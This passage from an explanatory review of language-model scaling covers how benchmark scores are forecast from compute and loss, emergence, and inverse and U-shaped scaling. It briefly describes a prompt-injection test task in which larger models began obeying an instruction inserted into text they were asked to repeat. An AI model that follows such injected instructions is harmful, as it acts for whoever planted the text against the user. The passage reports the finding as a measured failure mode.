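Another tenfold increase, to 10²² FLOPs, divides 0.2877 by 1.776 again, giving 0.162, and e^(−0.162) is about 0.85. The corrected score rises by 15 points with the first tenfold increase and by 10 with the second. On a four-option test, the corresponding raw accuracies are 70%, 81% and 89%.

The forecast is sensitive to noise in the measured scores. If the score at 10²¹ FLOPs were 0.77 instead of 0.75, the forecast for 10²² FLOPs would be 0.87, and if it were 0.73, the forecast would be 0.82. Real fits use many more than two points, so noise in any one score affects them less.

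Krajewski and colleagues ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and tested the formula on 12 benchmarks. They fitted it to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, leaving out scores less than 5 points above chance, and predicted scores for runs with up to 6.7 times more compute. The mean absolute error was 2.0 points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. A more flexible formula, which allows one bend in the curve, had a mean error of 2.5 points.

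A second version of the law takes parameters and tokens separately:

−log Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

This is the Hoffmann formula without its floor, so it predicts a perfect score with unlimited compute. Its mean error was 1.8 points on a test set of large runs and runs with unusually many tokens per parameter. Some benchmarks contain questions whose accepted answers are wrong or ambiguous, so Krajewski and colleagues also give a version with a lower maximum score.

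The formula's constants hold only for one data mix. When Krajewski and colleagues trained on C4 alone instead of a mix that included code and mathematics, the formula still fitted eight general benchmarks, but scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance.

### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI had published a direct forecast of this kind two years earlier, for a much longer extrapolation. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes predictions for HumanEval, a set of programming problems that a model solves by writing short Python functions. OpenAI fitted the law to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and recorded its predictions before GPT-4 had finished training. The law was

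−average of log(pass rate) = α/C^k

OpenAI averages the negative logarithm of the pass rate over a chosen group of problems, where the pass rate is the pass@1 of a single problem. Krajewski and colleagues instead take the logarithm of the average score, which can behave very differently. If two problems have pass rates of 0.9 and 0.01 and the second rate doubles to 0.02, the average score rises only from 0.455 to 0.460, while OpenAI's measure falls from 2.36 to 2.01. OpenAI's measure therefore shows progress on hard problems long before that progress has much effect on the benchmark score.

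The drawback is that every model in the fit has to solve each problem at least once, because the logarithm of zero is undefined, and estimating a very low pass rate takes many attempts. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The report's chart covers the third-easiest group, for which the forecast was very accurate. OpenAI says the forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

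This is strong evidence that a developer can forecast the average over a group of similar problems across a thousandfold gap in compute. The forecast left out the hardest problems, so it does not cover the whole HumanEval score. It also does not extend to individual problems, on which OpenAI notes that performance may occasionally get worse with scale.

### Whether two stages compound the error

Krajewski and colleagues argue that two-stage prediction is less accurate than direct prediction because errors in the forecast loss grow when the second stage converts the loss to accuracy. They fitted both kinds of law to their own training runs. The direct law had a mean absolute error of 1.5 points. Two-stage prediction had an error of 4.4 points with a straight line as its second stage and 4.7 points with a sigmoid.

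Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite. When they merged their two formulas into one that predicted accuracy directly from parameters and tokens, the average error rose from about 4 points to more than 30.

The two direct formulas were very different, however. The merged formula had seven constants, and Bhagia and colleagues could fit it only to their 16 finished models, because merging the stages ruled out using intermediate checkpoints. On CommonsenseQA, the fitted curve did not depend on model size at all. Krajewski and colleagues fitted only two constants per benchmark, to many more finished runs. They also extrapolated by a factor of at most 6.7 in compute, whereas Bhagia and colleagues predicted models with roughly 80 and 200 times the compute of their largest ladder model. The merged formula's failure is therefore weak evidence against direct prediction, and the direct law's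 success at 6.7 times the compute does not show that it would have done better at 200 times.

Multiplying a small error in predicted loss by the slope of the second-stage curve gives the resulting error in predicted accuracy. A sigmoid's slope is at most |a|k/4, where |a| is the distance between its lower and upper limits and k sets its steepness. With the constants that Bhagia and colleagues fitted, an error of 0.01 bits per byte changes the predicted accuracy by up to 2.3 percentage points on HellaSwag and up to 0.5 on CommonsenseQA.

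Accuracy changes much more steeply with some intermediate measures. Bhagia and colleagues also tried a loss that compares the correct answer with the wrong ones. Given its true value, this loss predicted accuracy better than the ordinary task loss did. But on PIQA, which has two options per question, accuracy rose from chance to 83% as this loss fell from 0.69 to 0.65. An error of 0.6% in the predicted loss became an error of 2.9% in the predicted accuracy.

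Bhagia and colleagues tested the second stage alone by using the target models' actual loss, which shows how much of the error comes from the first stage. The average relative error was 3.7% for the smaller target and 3.5% for the larger, compared with 5.2% and 5.8% using the predicted loss. More than half of the error would therefore have remained even with a perfect loss forecast.

The effect also varied by task. For the smaller target, using the predicted loss raised the error on ARC-Challenge from 7.6% to 16.9%. It lowered the error on Winogrande, which tests what pronouns refer to, from 23.7% to 8.9%, because the errors in the two stages partly canceled out.

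Compounding therefore explains only part of the inaccuracy of two-stage forecasts. The rest comes from the curve between loss and accuracy, which may have the wrong shape or be fitted to too few points at high scores. Krajewski and colleagues' comparison is consistent with this. They write that two-stage laws often fit the training data better but extrapolate badly. On average, however, their direct law fit the training data more closely as well.

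When small models score above chance and the target is within a factor of about seven in compute, the direct law is simpler and better supported. Two-stage prediction, however, can use every checkpoint and lets a developer see which stage failed.

### Fits across public models

All these methods require a series of models with the same recipe. Ruan (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoided new training by using about 100 models that other developers had published. Such models differ too much in data and design for one curve from compute to score. Ruan's solution was to summarize each model's results on standard benchmarks with a few underlying capability measures. In outline, the model is

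capability = a + b × log C

score = h / (1 + e^(−(w × capability + v)))

Each model family has its own a and b, which describe how efficiently it turns compute into capability. The constants h, w and v depend on the benchmark and are the same for all families. Two families can therefore need very different amounts of compute to reach the same score and still lie on the same curve when scores are plotted against capability instead of compute.

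Ruan used this method to predict several abilities that seemed to appear suddenly in larger models, using only the results of smaller ones. Ruan also predicted how well GPT-4 would carry out multi-step tasks as an agent, based on its scores on simpler tests. This second forecast shows that results on different tests are closely related, but a developer could not have made it before training GPT-4 because it requires the model's own benchmark scores.

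Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used public models to estimate the score that a developer could reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. They collected results for about 5,000 existing model versions and tested more than 2,000 others, most of them after post-training. Models with the same pretraining compute had widely different scores, so they fitted a boundary near the top of the range instead of an average:

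q(C) = y₀ + H / (1 + e^(−(a + b × log₁₀ C)))

The constants y₀ and H set the bottom and height of the curve. Zhang and colleagues chose them, along with a and b, so that about 98% of models at each level of compute would score below q. At 10²⁴ FLOPs, q was 83% on IFEval (a test of following instructions), 56% on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), and 54% on the hardest level of MATH (a set of competition problems).

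They then tested whether a boundary fitted to models from one period held for models released in the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. A boundary that is far too high would also meet this standard, because the share can never exceed 100%. On a second measure, which takes into account how far each score lies from the boundary, the sigmoid did about 21% better than a constant that ignored compute. Compute therefore helps predict the best attainable score, but a constant for each benchmark was already a fair guess.

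For models with 13 billion parameters, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the boundary for MATH rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, it rose from 15% to 52%. Base models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH and IFEval, which suggests that post-training matters more for those two benchmarks. A forecast from pretraining compute becomes outdated when developers improve post-training.

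### Learned predictors

A fitted formula assumes the curve has a particular shape. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small neural network, NeuNeu, to learn the shapes from past training runs. NeuNeu predicts a range of likely accuracies on a task later in a run from three inputs: the model's accuracy history on that task, the compute between measurements, and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 tokens of held-out text.

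Hu and colleagues trained NeuNeu on data from 144 public training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, including each run's results on 66 tasks. They then tested how well it predicted the last 80% of new runs from the first 20%. The new runs included models of up to 12 billion parameters and a model with a different architecture. NeuNeu's mean absolute error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for a sigmoid that maps loss to accuracy. Its 80% prediction intervals contained 77.6% of the true scores, so its uncertainty estimates were nearly right.

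Hu and colleagues gave the sigmoid an advantage by supplying the true future loss. But the sigmoid used the same curve for every run, while NeuNeu used the new model's past accuracy on the task. Access to these past accuracies seems to account for most of the difference. A version of NeuNeu that received only past accuracies, with no information about loss, had an average error of about 2.1 points on the same tasks. Adding the average token probability to this version made it worse on eight of the ten benchmarks. The individual token probabilities improved the forecast only slightly.

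The 66 tasks are also less varied than 66 separate benchmarks would be, because 57 of them are subjects within MMLU. NeuNeu's error on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, was still 5.3 points.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) keeps a simple formula but replaces the quantity in it with proxy metrics. These measure how closely a weaker model's predictions follow a solution written by an expert, either a person or a stronger model. One metric is the share of tokens in the solution that are among the model's five most likely choices. Others measure the model's uncertainty or give more weight to rare words. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still predict many steps of the solution, so these metrics can change while the benchmark score stays at chance.

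Patel and colleagues tested the forecasts on OLMo-3-7B, whose developers have released its intermediate checkpoints. They fitted curves to the first 80,000 training steps and predicted accuracy after 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many. The average error across ten benchmarks was 2.4 points when predicting from proxy metrics, 5.9 from the loss on web text and 5.5 from compute.

The errors behind these averages varied widely between benchmarks. On HellaSwag, the proxy forecast missed by 0.3 points and the loss forecast by 9.4. On ARC-Easy, the proxy forecast missed by 4.9 points and the loss forecast by 0.1. The proxy forecast was the best of the three on five of the ten benchmarks. All the results come from a single training run. The best metric also varied from task to task, so Patel and colleagues had to choose one by testing how well each metric extrapolated within the early checkpoints.

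NeuNeu and the proxy forecasts both predict the rest of a training run that has already started, so a developer could use them to decide whether to stop it. Choosing a model's size before training requires a forecast across models, and Patel and colleagues note that they have not shown whether their curves extend across models.

### Why an average is easier to predict than a single task

Benchmark scores go up and down during training even when the model is improving. In the ladder experiments, the standard deviation of a 1.3-billion-parameter model's accuracy over its last ten checkpoints was 0.10 points on MMLU and 0.95 points on OpenBookQA. Part of this difference comes from the number of questions, since one changed answer moves the MMLU score by 0.007 points and the OpenBookQA score by 0.2. The number of questions is not the only cause, because ARC-Easy has more questions than PIQA but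 its scores varied more.

This kind of noise can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose one model is truly 1 point better than another on OpenBookQA, and both scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.95 points. The difference between two single checkpoints then has a standard deviation of 1.34 points, and the better model will appear worse about 23% of the time. Averaging ten checkpoints of each model would cut this to about 1% if the checkpoints' errors were independent. Neighboring checkpoints share most of their training, so the real benefit is likely to be smaller.

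*Signal and Noise* (2025) measures the signal and noise of 30 benchmarks using 375 models with 60 million to 32 billion parameters. Signal is how well a benchmark separates better models from worse ones, and noise is how much its score varies between training steps. Small experiments led to more reliable decisions on benchmarks with a higher signal-to-noise ratio, and scaling-law predictions had smaller errors on benchmarks with less noise. Averaging the results of several checkpoints consistently helped. Removing the noisiest subtasks from a benchmark also consistently helped, so a smaller test can be more informative than a larger one.

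Bhagia and colleagues found the same connection in their ten tasks (the eight in the table plus BoolQ and Winogrande), with a correlation of 0.82 between the noise in the task loss and the error of the second stage for the smaller target. Most of this correlation comes from Winogrande, which had both the noisiest loss and the largest error. Without it, the correlation is only about 0.33. The larger set of benchmarks in *Signal and Noise* is better evidence for the connection.

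An average over tasks reduces noise in the same way as an average over checkpoints. Suppose that forecasts for single tasks have errors with a standard deviation of σ, and that each pair of errors has a correlation of r. The error of the average over n tasks then has a standard deviation of

σ × √(r + (1 − r)/n)

If σ is 8 points and errors on the 17 tasks are independent (r = 0), the typical error in the predicted average is only 1.9 points, because forecasts that are too high on some tasks offset those that are too low on others. This helps explain why Gadre and colleagues could predict the average of 17 tasks so much better than HellaSwag or ARC-Easy alone. It also fits with a 2025 review by Lourie, Hu and Cho, which found predictable scaling on only 39% of individual tasks.

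Averaging cannot remove an error that the tasks share. If the correlation r between the errors on any two tasks is 0.2, the error of the average over 17 tasks is 4.0 points, and even with an unlimited number of tasks it would be 3.6. Tasks share an error when something affects all their scores, such as a wrong forecast of the loss or a change in the training data between the small models and the large one.

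## Benchmarks whose scores jump, stall or fall as models grow

An average over many tasks can rise smoothly even when scores on some of the tasks do not. In emergence, a benchmark score stays near chance over a range of scales and then rises sharply. In inverse scaling, the score falls as models grow. In U-shaped scaling, it falls at first and then recovers in larger models, and in inverted-U scaling, it rises at first and then falls. The table gives invented scores for four models on a test where guessing earns 25%.

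| Pattern | Smallest model | Second | Third | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence | 25% | 25% | 27% | 60% |
| Inverse scaling | 50% | 41% | 30% | 22% |
| U-shaped scaling | 50% | 35% | 40% | 75% |
| Inverted-U scaling | 40% | 62% | 55% | 38% |

Noise can make scores appear to jump, stall or fall as models grow. On a test with 300 questions, the score of a model with a true success rate of 50% has a standard error of 2.9 percentage points. The difference between two such models' scores has a standard error of about 4.1 points if their errors are independent, so a drop of 5 points from one size to the next is weak evidence of inverse scaling. On MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, the standard error of the difference is 0.6 points.

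Adding questions to a benchmark does not remove variation between training runs, so a real trend should also appear with other random seeds and, ideally, in other model families.

### How many tasks scale predictably

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to the results of Gadre and colleagues, who had predicted the average of 17 tasks so well. Those results covered 46 tasks in all. Lourie and colleagues sorted the 46 scaling curves into six groups. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, improved predictably, which meant that their scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as exponentiating it. The other 28 tasks fell into five groups:

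- inverse, where scores got worse as the loss improved
- nonmonotonic, where the trend changed direction
- noisy, where scores improved but scattered widely
- trendless, where scores had no clear relation to the loss
- breakthrough, where scores followed an S-shaped curve that is hard to extrapolate from its flat part.

The tasks came from established tests such as BoolQ, HellaSwag and BIG-Bench, to which many researchers contributed more than 200 tasks. Irregular scaling is therefore easy to find in ordinary benchmarks.

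The choice of held-out text also affected the results. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama by plotting task scores against held-out loss, to see which dataset gave the higher score at the same loss. On HellaSwag, the two curves coincided when the held-out text came from C4, but training on C4 looked much better when the held-out text was code in 100 programming languages. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, training on RedPajama looked better when the held-out text came from C4, and training on C4 looked better when it was code.

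The models' answers were the same in both cases, so changing the held-out text only moved the points sideways on the graph. RedPajama includes program code, while C4 is mostly ordinary web text. Training on RedPajama therefore probably lowers the loss on code without improving HellaSwag answers to the same degree, which makes RedPajama look worse when models with the same loss on code are compared.

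Details of the test mattered too. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared both in the older results and in DataDecide, a 2025 project with models of 20 million to 1 billion parameters. Three of the ten had clearly different trends:

- On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in the older results but followed a clean scaling law in DataDecide. The older version of the test had fewer answer options, which changes the score for guessing.
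- On BoolQ, DataDecide had no visible trend, because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. A trend appeared over the wider range in the older results.
- On MMLU, scores rose in both projects, but the shape of the curve and the amount of noise differed.

The two projects also used different prompts, question formats and network designs, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one choice.

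Lourie and colleagues concede that their data come from only two projects, which may share biases they missed. They also limit their conclusion to current practice. Training neural networks was once unreliable but became routine as methods improved, and they think the same could happen with forecasting task scores.

The 39% figure is compatible with the good fits that other researchers report. Gadre and colleagues accurately forecast an average, and only over tasks on which small models already beat chance. Bhagia and colleagues and Krajewski and colleagues fitted S-shaped curves, which Lourie and colleagues classify as breakthrough scaling. Some of the 28 irregular tasks might therefore count as predictable with a more flexible formula and larger models in the fit. The 39% is also the share of tasks on which a line fits existing results well, not the success rate of forecasts for models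 left out of the fit.

### Abilities that small models seem to lack

Researchers had argued about the breakthrough group for several years. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They concluded that extrapolating the results of smaller models is not enough to predict such an ability. Many of their examples used few-shot prompting, which puts a few solved problems before the question. The table gives the scale at which four of these abilities appeared.

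| Test | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction, 3 digits | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Addition and subtraction, 4–5 digits | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

A benchmark score that stays flat as models grow can still rise at larger sizes. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored at chance even at its largest size, and its developers suggested that the network design or the training objective might be at fault. Google's PaLM, which also predicts text from left to right, later beat chance when it was scaled from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters.

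Wei and colleagues did not claim that each ability has a fixed threshold. LaMDA, another Google model family, needed 68 billion parameters for the 3-digit arithmetic that GPT-3 could do with 13 billion. They also considered whether strict scoring might hide gradual progress. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved in small models whose scores were still near chance, but they could not use this to predict the scale at which scores would rise. They doubted that a lack of partial credit fully explained the jumps, because scores also jumped on classification tasks.

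### How a metric can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring method causes many of these jumps. Their argument has four premises:

1. The loss per token falls smoothly as a model family grows, for example as L = (N/c)^α with a negative α.
2. The probability p of getting a token right is e^(−L), so it rises smoothly toward 1.
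3. Exact-match scoring gives credit only if every token in the answer is right. If errors on different tokens are independent, a model gets an answer of n tokens right with probability pⁿ.
4. A test with a limited number of questions cannot distinguish a very low success rate from zero.

A score can therefore stay at zero over a wide range of model sizes and then rise steeply, even if nothing changes abruptly in the models themselves. The table shows the calculation for a 20-token answer.

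| Probability that each token is right | Exact answer | Expected number of wrong tokens | Chance of scoring zero on 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.08% | 6 | 92% |
| 0.80 | 1% | 4 | 31% |
| 0.90 | 12% | 2 | about 0 |
| 0.95 | 36% | 1 | about 0 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 0.2 | about 0 |

If a 20-token answer counts as correct only when every token is right, and token errors are independent, raising per-token accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80 removes an average of two wrong tokens per answer, but the gain could easily be invisible on a 100-question test. Raising per-token accuracy from 0.90 to 0.99 removes fewer than two wrong tokens but increases the score by about 70 points. Multiple-choice scoring can have a similar effect, because the score on a question changes only when the correct option overtakes the others.

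Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the argument on arithmetic with four models of the GPT-3 family. With exact-match scoring, accuracy on longer answers jumped at the largest size. When they scored the same outputs by the number of token edits needed to correct them, performance improved smoothly with model size. They then generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models scored above chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as the formula pⁿ implies. This is strong evidence for the argument on these tasks, since both metrics scored the same outputs.

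They next examined published claims of emergence on BIG-Bench. Two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, accounted for more than 92% of them. That share depends partly on how many tasks use those metrics, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. As a more direct test, they rescored tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice accuracy had jumped. The jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the predicted probabilities. Finally, they deliberately produced jumps in image models. For instance, networks that improved gradually at classifying single handwritten characters seemed to gain the ability suddenly when they had to classify several in a row correctly to score a point.

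The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that scores on some tasks, including modular arithmetic and a task on chemical elements, still jump after the metric is changed. It also criticizes the numerical test for emergence that Schaeffer and colleagues used in part of their BIG-Bench analysis. The test divides the range of a model family's scores by the typical step between neighboring sizes. For example, scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% give 85/10, or 8.5. This is far below the survey's stated cutoff of 100, so the test misses the jump from 20% to 90%.

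Even where the metric explains the jump, the exact-match score can remain hard to forecast. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors on different tokens are not independent. If a model gets 90% of tokens right and its errors are independent, about 12% of its 20-token answers will be entirely correct. If the same number of errors all fell in one tenth of the answers, 90% would be entirely correct. A forecaster therefore needs to know how errors cluster as well as how often they occur. The exact-match score also matters to anyone who needs a working program or a correct sum, even if the number of wrong tokens falls smoothly.

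Schaeffer and colleagues claim that some reported emergent abilities are products of the analysis. They do not say that language models cannot have such abilities.

### Thresholds in loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found jumps in scores that remained under continuous metrics. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested checkpoints on 12 English and Chinese benchmarks. On eight, scores improved from the start as the pretraining loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam set C-Eval, and GSM8K in both languages), all three models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved.

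Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The average probability of the correct option also stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score, for which lower is better, improved earlier, but this did not mean that the models knew more answers. On a question with four options, a model that gives each option a probability of 0.25 has a Brier score of

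0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

A model that is always certain of option A scores 0 on the quarter of questions where A is correct and 2 on the rest, for an average of 1.5. If training only makes this model less certain, its Brier score can fall from 1.5 to 0.75 while its answers remain guesses. The measured Brier scores before the threshold were 0.75 or worse. The smooth Brier curves that Schaeffer and colleagues found for LaMDA therefore don't by themselves show that its abilities grew smoothly.

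Du and colleagues propose to define emergence by loss instead of size: an ability is emergent if models with a higher pretraining loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. With a fixed amount of data, the loss falls toward a floor L∞ as L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α. A threshold at loss η then corresponds to a model size of

N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

A smaller model trained on more data can reach the same loss as a larger one, which helps explain why an ability can appear at different sizes in different model families.

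The loss threshold of 2.2 depends on the tokenizer and training data, so it does not carry over to other developers' models. Du and colleagues tried continuous metrics only on the two exam benchmarks, so strict scoring might still explain the jump on GSM8K, where the model has to produce the exact final answer. The question format may also partly explain the MMLU threshold, since Bhagia and colleagues found that small models beat chance when scored on the answer text instead of the option letters. The loss-based definition also does not help a developer find a threshold that no model has yet crossed.

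### Training runs that succeed or fail

Both sides of this debate mostly relied on one training run per model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues instead trained many models that differed only in their random seed. In one experiment, they trained 200 small transformers at each model size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results split into two clusters, with some runs solving most of the longer problems and others almost none.

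The probability of success rose gradually with model size, even though results from single runs could jump from failure to success. As a simplified example, suppose a successful run scores 90%, a failed run scores 5%, and the probability of success at four model sizes is 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The average score then rises steadily, from 13.5% to 30.5%, 56% and 81.5%. A researcher who trains one model per size will see only scores of 5% and 90%, and the jump may come at any of the four sizes. There is also a 12% chance (0.3 × 0.4) that the second model succeeds and the third fails, which would look like inverse scaling.

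Some of the change was abrupt. Networks below a minimum capacity never succeeded at the longer additions, and some runs began to succeed once the networks had three layers. But most runs succeeded only at sizes well above this minimum, so a researcher who trained just one model of each size would usually overestimate it.

Zhao and colleagues still found the two clusters when they replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token of the answer. Scoring thresholds therefore cannot be the only cause of the clusters. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary.

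Training a large language model 80 times would be too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the final layers to random values, and continued training on a mix of news text and MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU questions in the mix, the 80 runs of the smaller model split into two groups, one scoring near 0% and the other 25% or above. All runs of the larger model scored around chance (25%) or better. Across runs, the loss on MMLU answers also formed separate clusters, while the distribution of ordinary training loss had a single smooth peak.

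These results show that runs with nearly the same pretraining loss can have very different benchmark scores. They are weaker evidence about knowledge, because the runs near 0% had failed to learn the multiple-choice format. It is also uncertain how often full pretraining runs of a much larger model would differ in this way.

Differences between random seeds can make the average score U-shaped as models grow. On a counting task, the average score fell over part of the range of model sizes because runs became less likely to succeed, even though the average among successful runs kept rising.

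### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Chance cannot explain every falling score. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports on a public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse. The organizers asked for at least 300 examples per task and checked the trends on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, which entrants could not use to select their examples. The models in the contest were trained with about 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs. Of 99 submissions, 11 won prizes. Human workers agreed with the intended answers at least 98% of the time on samples from each winning task, so faulty answer keys do not explain the results.

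One winning task, Hindsight Neglect, asks whether a person was right to take a bet. In one question, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and he takes the bet and wins. The expected value is −$46.70, so the correct answer is no. The prompt first gives ten solved examples in which every good bet wins and every bad bet loses. A model can answer all ten correctly by looking only at the outcome, but that rule gives the wrong answer about David. Small models scored about as well as chance, and scores began to fall below chance at around 10²² FLOPs.

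Another winner, Memo Trap, tests whether a model can follow an instruction to change the ending of a well-known phrase, such as ending "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy" instead of "fonder". Larger models were more likely to choose the familiar ending. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on text memorized in pretraining and less on the instruction in the prompt.

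In some other tasks, models solved an easier problem instead of the intended one, such as answering a question as if the word "not" were missing. On Modus Tollens, a formal logic task, larger models seemed to do worse because they had learned mistakes that people often make. Scores fell from nearly 100% to nearly 0%, but this drop exaggerates the loss of ability. The correct answer to every question was yes, so a small model that always answered yes would get a perfect score without understanding logic.

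No task won either of the two higher prizes, partly because many entries did not show convincingly that the failure would have serious consequences in practice. Inverse scaling seems uncommon among tasks that were not chosen for showing it. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) cites a count in which 12 of 204 BIG-Bench tasks showed it.

### Reversals in larger models

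Many of the falling trends reversed at larger scales. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested PaLM on the 11 winning tasks. The largest PaLM model had about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. As model size increased, scores fell and then rose on six tasks (a U-shaped trend), rose throughout on one, and still fell on four.

Wei, Kim and colleagues suggest that each task contains a distractor, an easier task that conflicts with the real one. In their account, small models can do neither task, so they guess. Medium-sized models do the distractor task and give confidently wrong answers, while large models can ignore the distractor. Hindsight Neglect fits this account well. Accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, then rose to 100% with GPT-4. The explanation remains a hypothesis because nobody measured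 performance on the distractors separately.

Scores on Memo Trap did not recover in the same way. PaLM's score rose slightly at the largest size but stayed below that of the smallest model, and GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model. Wei, Kim and colleagues counted Memo Trap as U-shaped, which is technically correct but gives little indication of whether larger models can do the task. The largest PaLM model was also no better than the smallest on several other U-shaped tasks.

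Changing the prompt could also reverse a trend. Adding one solved example made scaling U-shaped or flat on the four remaining inverse tasks. With chain-of-thought prompting, where the model writes out intermediate steps before answering, scores on four tasks rose steadily with model size. Inverse scaling therefore often depends on the prompt as well as the task.

Performance can also improve with scale and then worsen. In the Prompt Injection task, a model has to repeat or capitalize a sentence even if the sentence contains a new instruction, such as a request to list the Seven Dwarfs. The loss on the correct output fell until about 10²¹ FLOPs and then rose, because larger models began to follow the inserted instruction. Since McKenzie and colleagues measured loss, a scoring threshold cannot have caused the reversal. A curve fitted to the smaller models would have predicted that the loss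 would keep falling.

### Inverse scaling in newer models

Recent models have less trouble with the original tasks, but the available retest varied the length of the models' reasoning, not their size. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) ran tasks from the contest on reasoning models, which write long chains of steps before they answer, and found little inverse scaling. They then built new tasks on which longer reasoning did lower accuracy. In one, the model has to count two pieces of fruit in a prompt that also contains irrelevant mathematics. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to about 85–90% as its reasoning grew longer.

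*On the Limits of Scale* (2026) examined 375 cases in which a larger model that processes both images and text did worse than a smaller one on part of a benchmark. With chain-of-thought prompting, the typical gap disappeared, but the larger model still did clearly worse in 96 cases.

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found inverse scaling in a more practical task, forecasting quantities that grow faster and faster and may then collapse. They ranked up to 30 models by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. Each model received the rising part of a simulated epidemic as a list of numbers and predicted five percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th, for each later value. The rank correlation between ECI and forecast quality was −0.62, so more capable models tended to make worse forecasts. When the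 growth was linear and followed by the same kind of drop, the correlation was +0.61.

The more capable models detected the exponential growth and extended it further, which raised their high percentiles but hardly changed their low ones. For example, if weekly cases have doubled every week and now stand at 1,000, continuing the trend for ten weeks gives about a million. If the epidemic ends and cases fall to 200, a high percentile near a million has a far larger error than one at 3,000.

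The scoring rule again affected the result. On forecasts about a simulated strategy game, Merrill and colleagues found a correlation of −0.42 between capability and performance at the longest horizon when they used a score that covers the whole range of predicted values. The correlation was +0.45 when they used the Brier score on yes-or-no questions about whether a quantity would pass a given threshold. A threshold question caps the penalty for a wildly high forecast, so it can hide the kind of error that grew with capability. The continuous metric revealed inverse scaling here, although in the debate over emergence continuous metrics had mostly made irregular trends look smooth.

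Models ranked by ECI differ in data and post-training as well as size. Merrill and colleagues therefore also compared Llama 3.1 models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, each before and after post-training. Larger size and post-training each made the long-range epidemic forecasts worse, and the two effects reinforced each other.

The pattern also appeared in real data on measles, COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation, but identifying the data in the prompt sometimes changed it. When the prompt gave the country and starting date of the COVID-19 data, the correlation changed from −0.49 to +0.39. Identifying the hyperinflation data made no difference, although the models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 direct questions.

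## Whether equal loss means equal ability

Two-stage prediction works only if a model's loss largely determines its benchmark score. In its strict form, the assumption is that two models with the same pretraining loss have the same downstream ability. For a given held-out text and a given test, a single function f would then turn any model's loss L into its score S:

S = f(L)

Apart from noise, f would be the same for every model size, network design, training dataset and kind of post-training.

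The assumption also matters for AI policy. In November 2026, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI developers use loss to set common limits on how far they advance. Such a limit treats models with the same loss as roughly equally capable.

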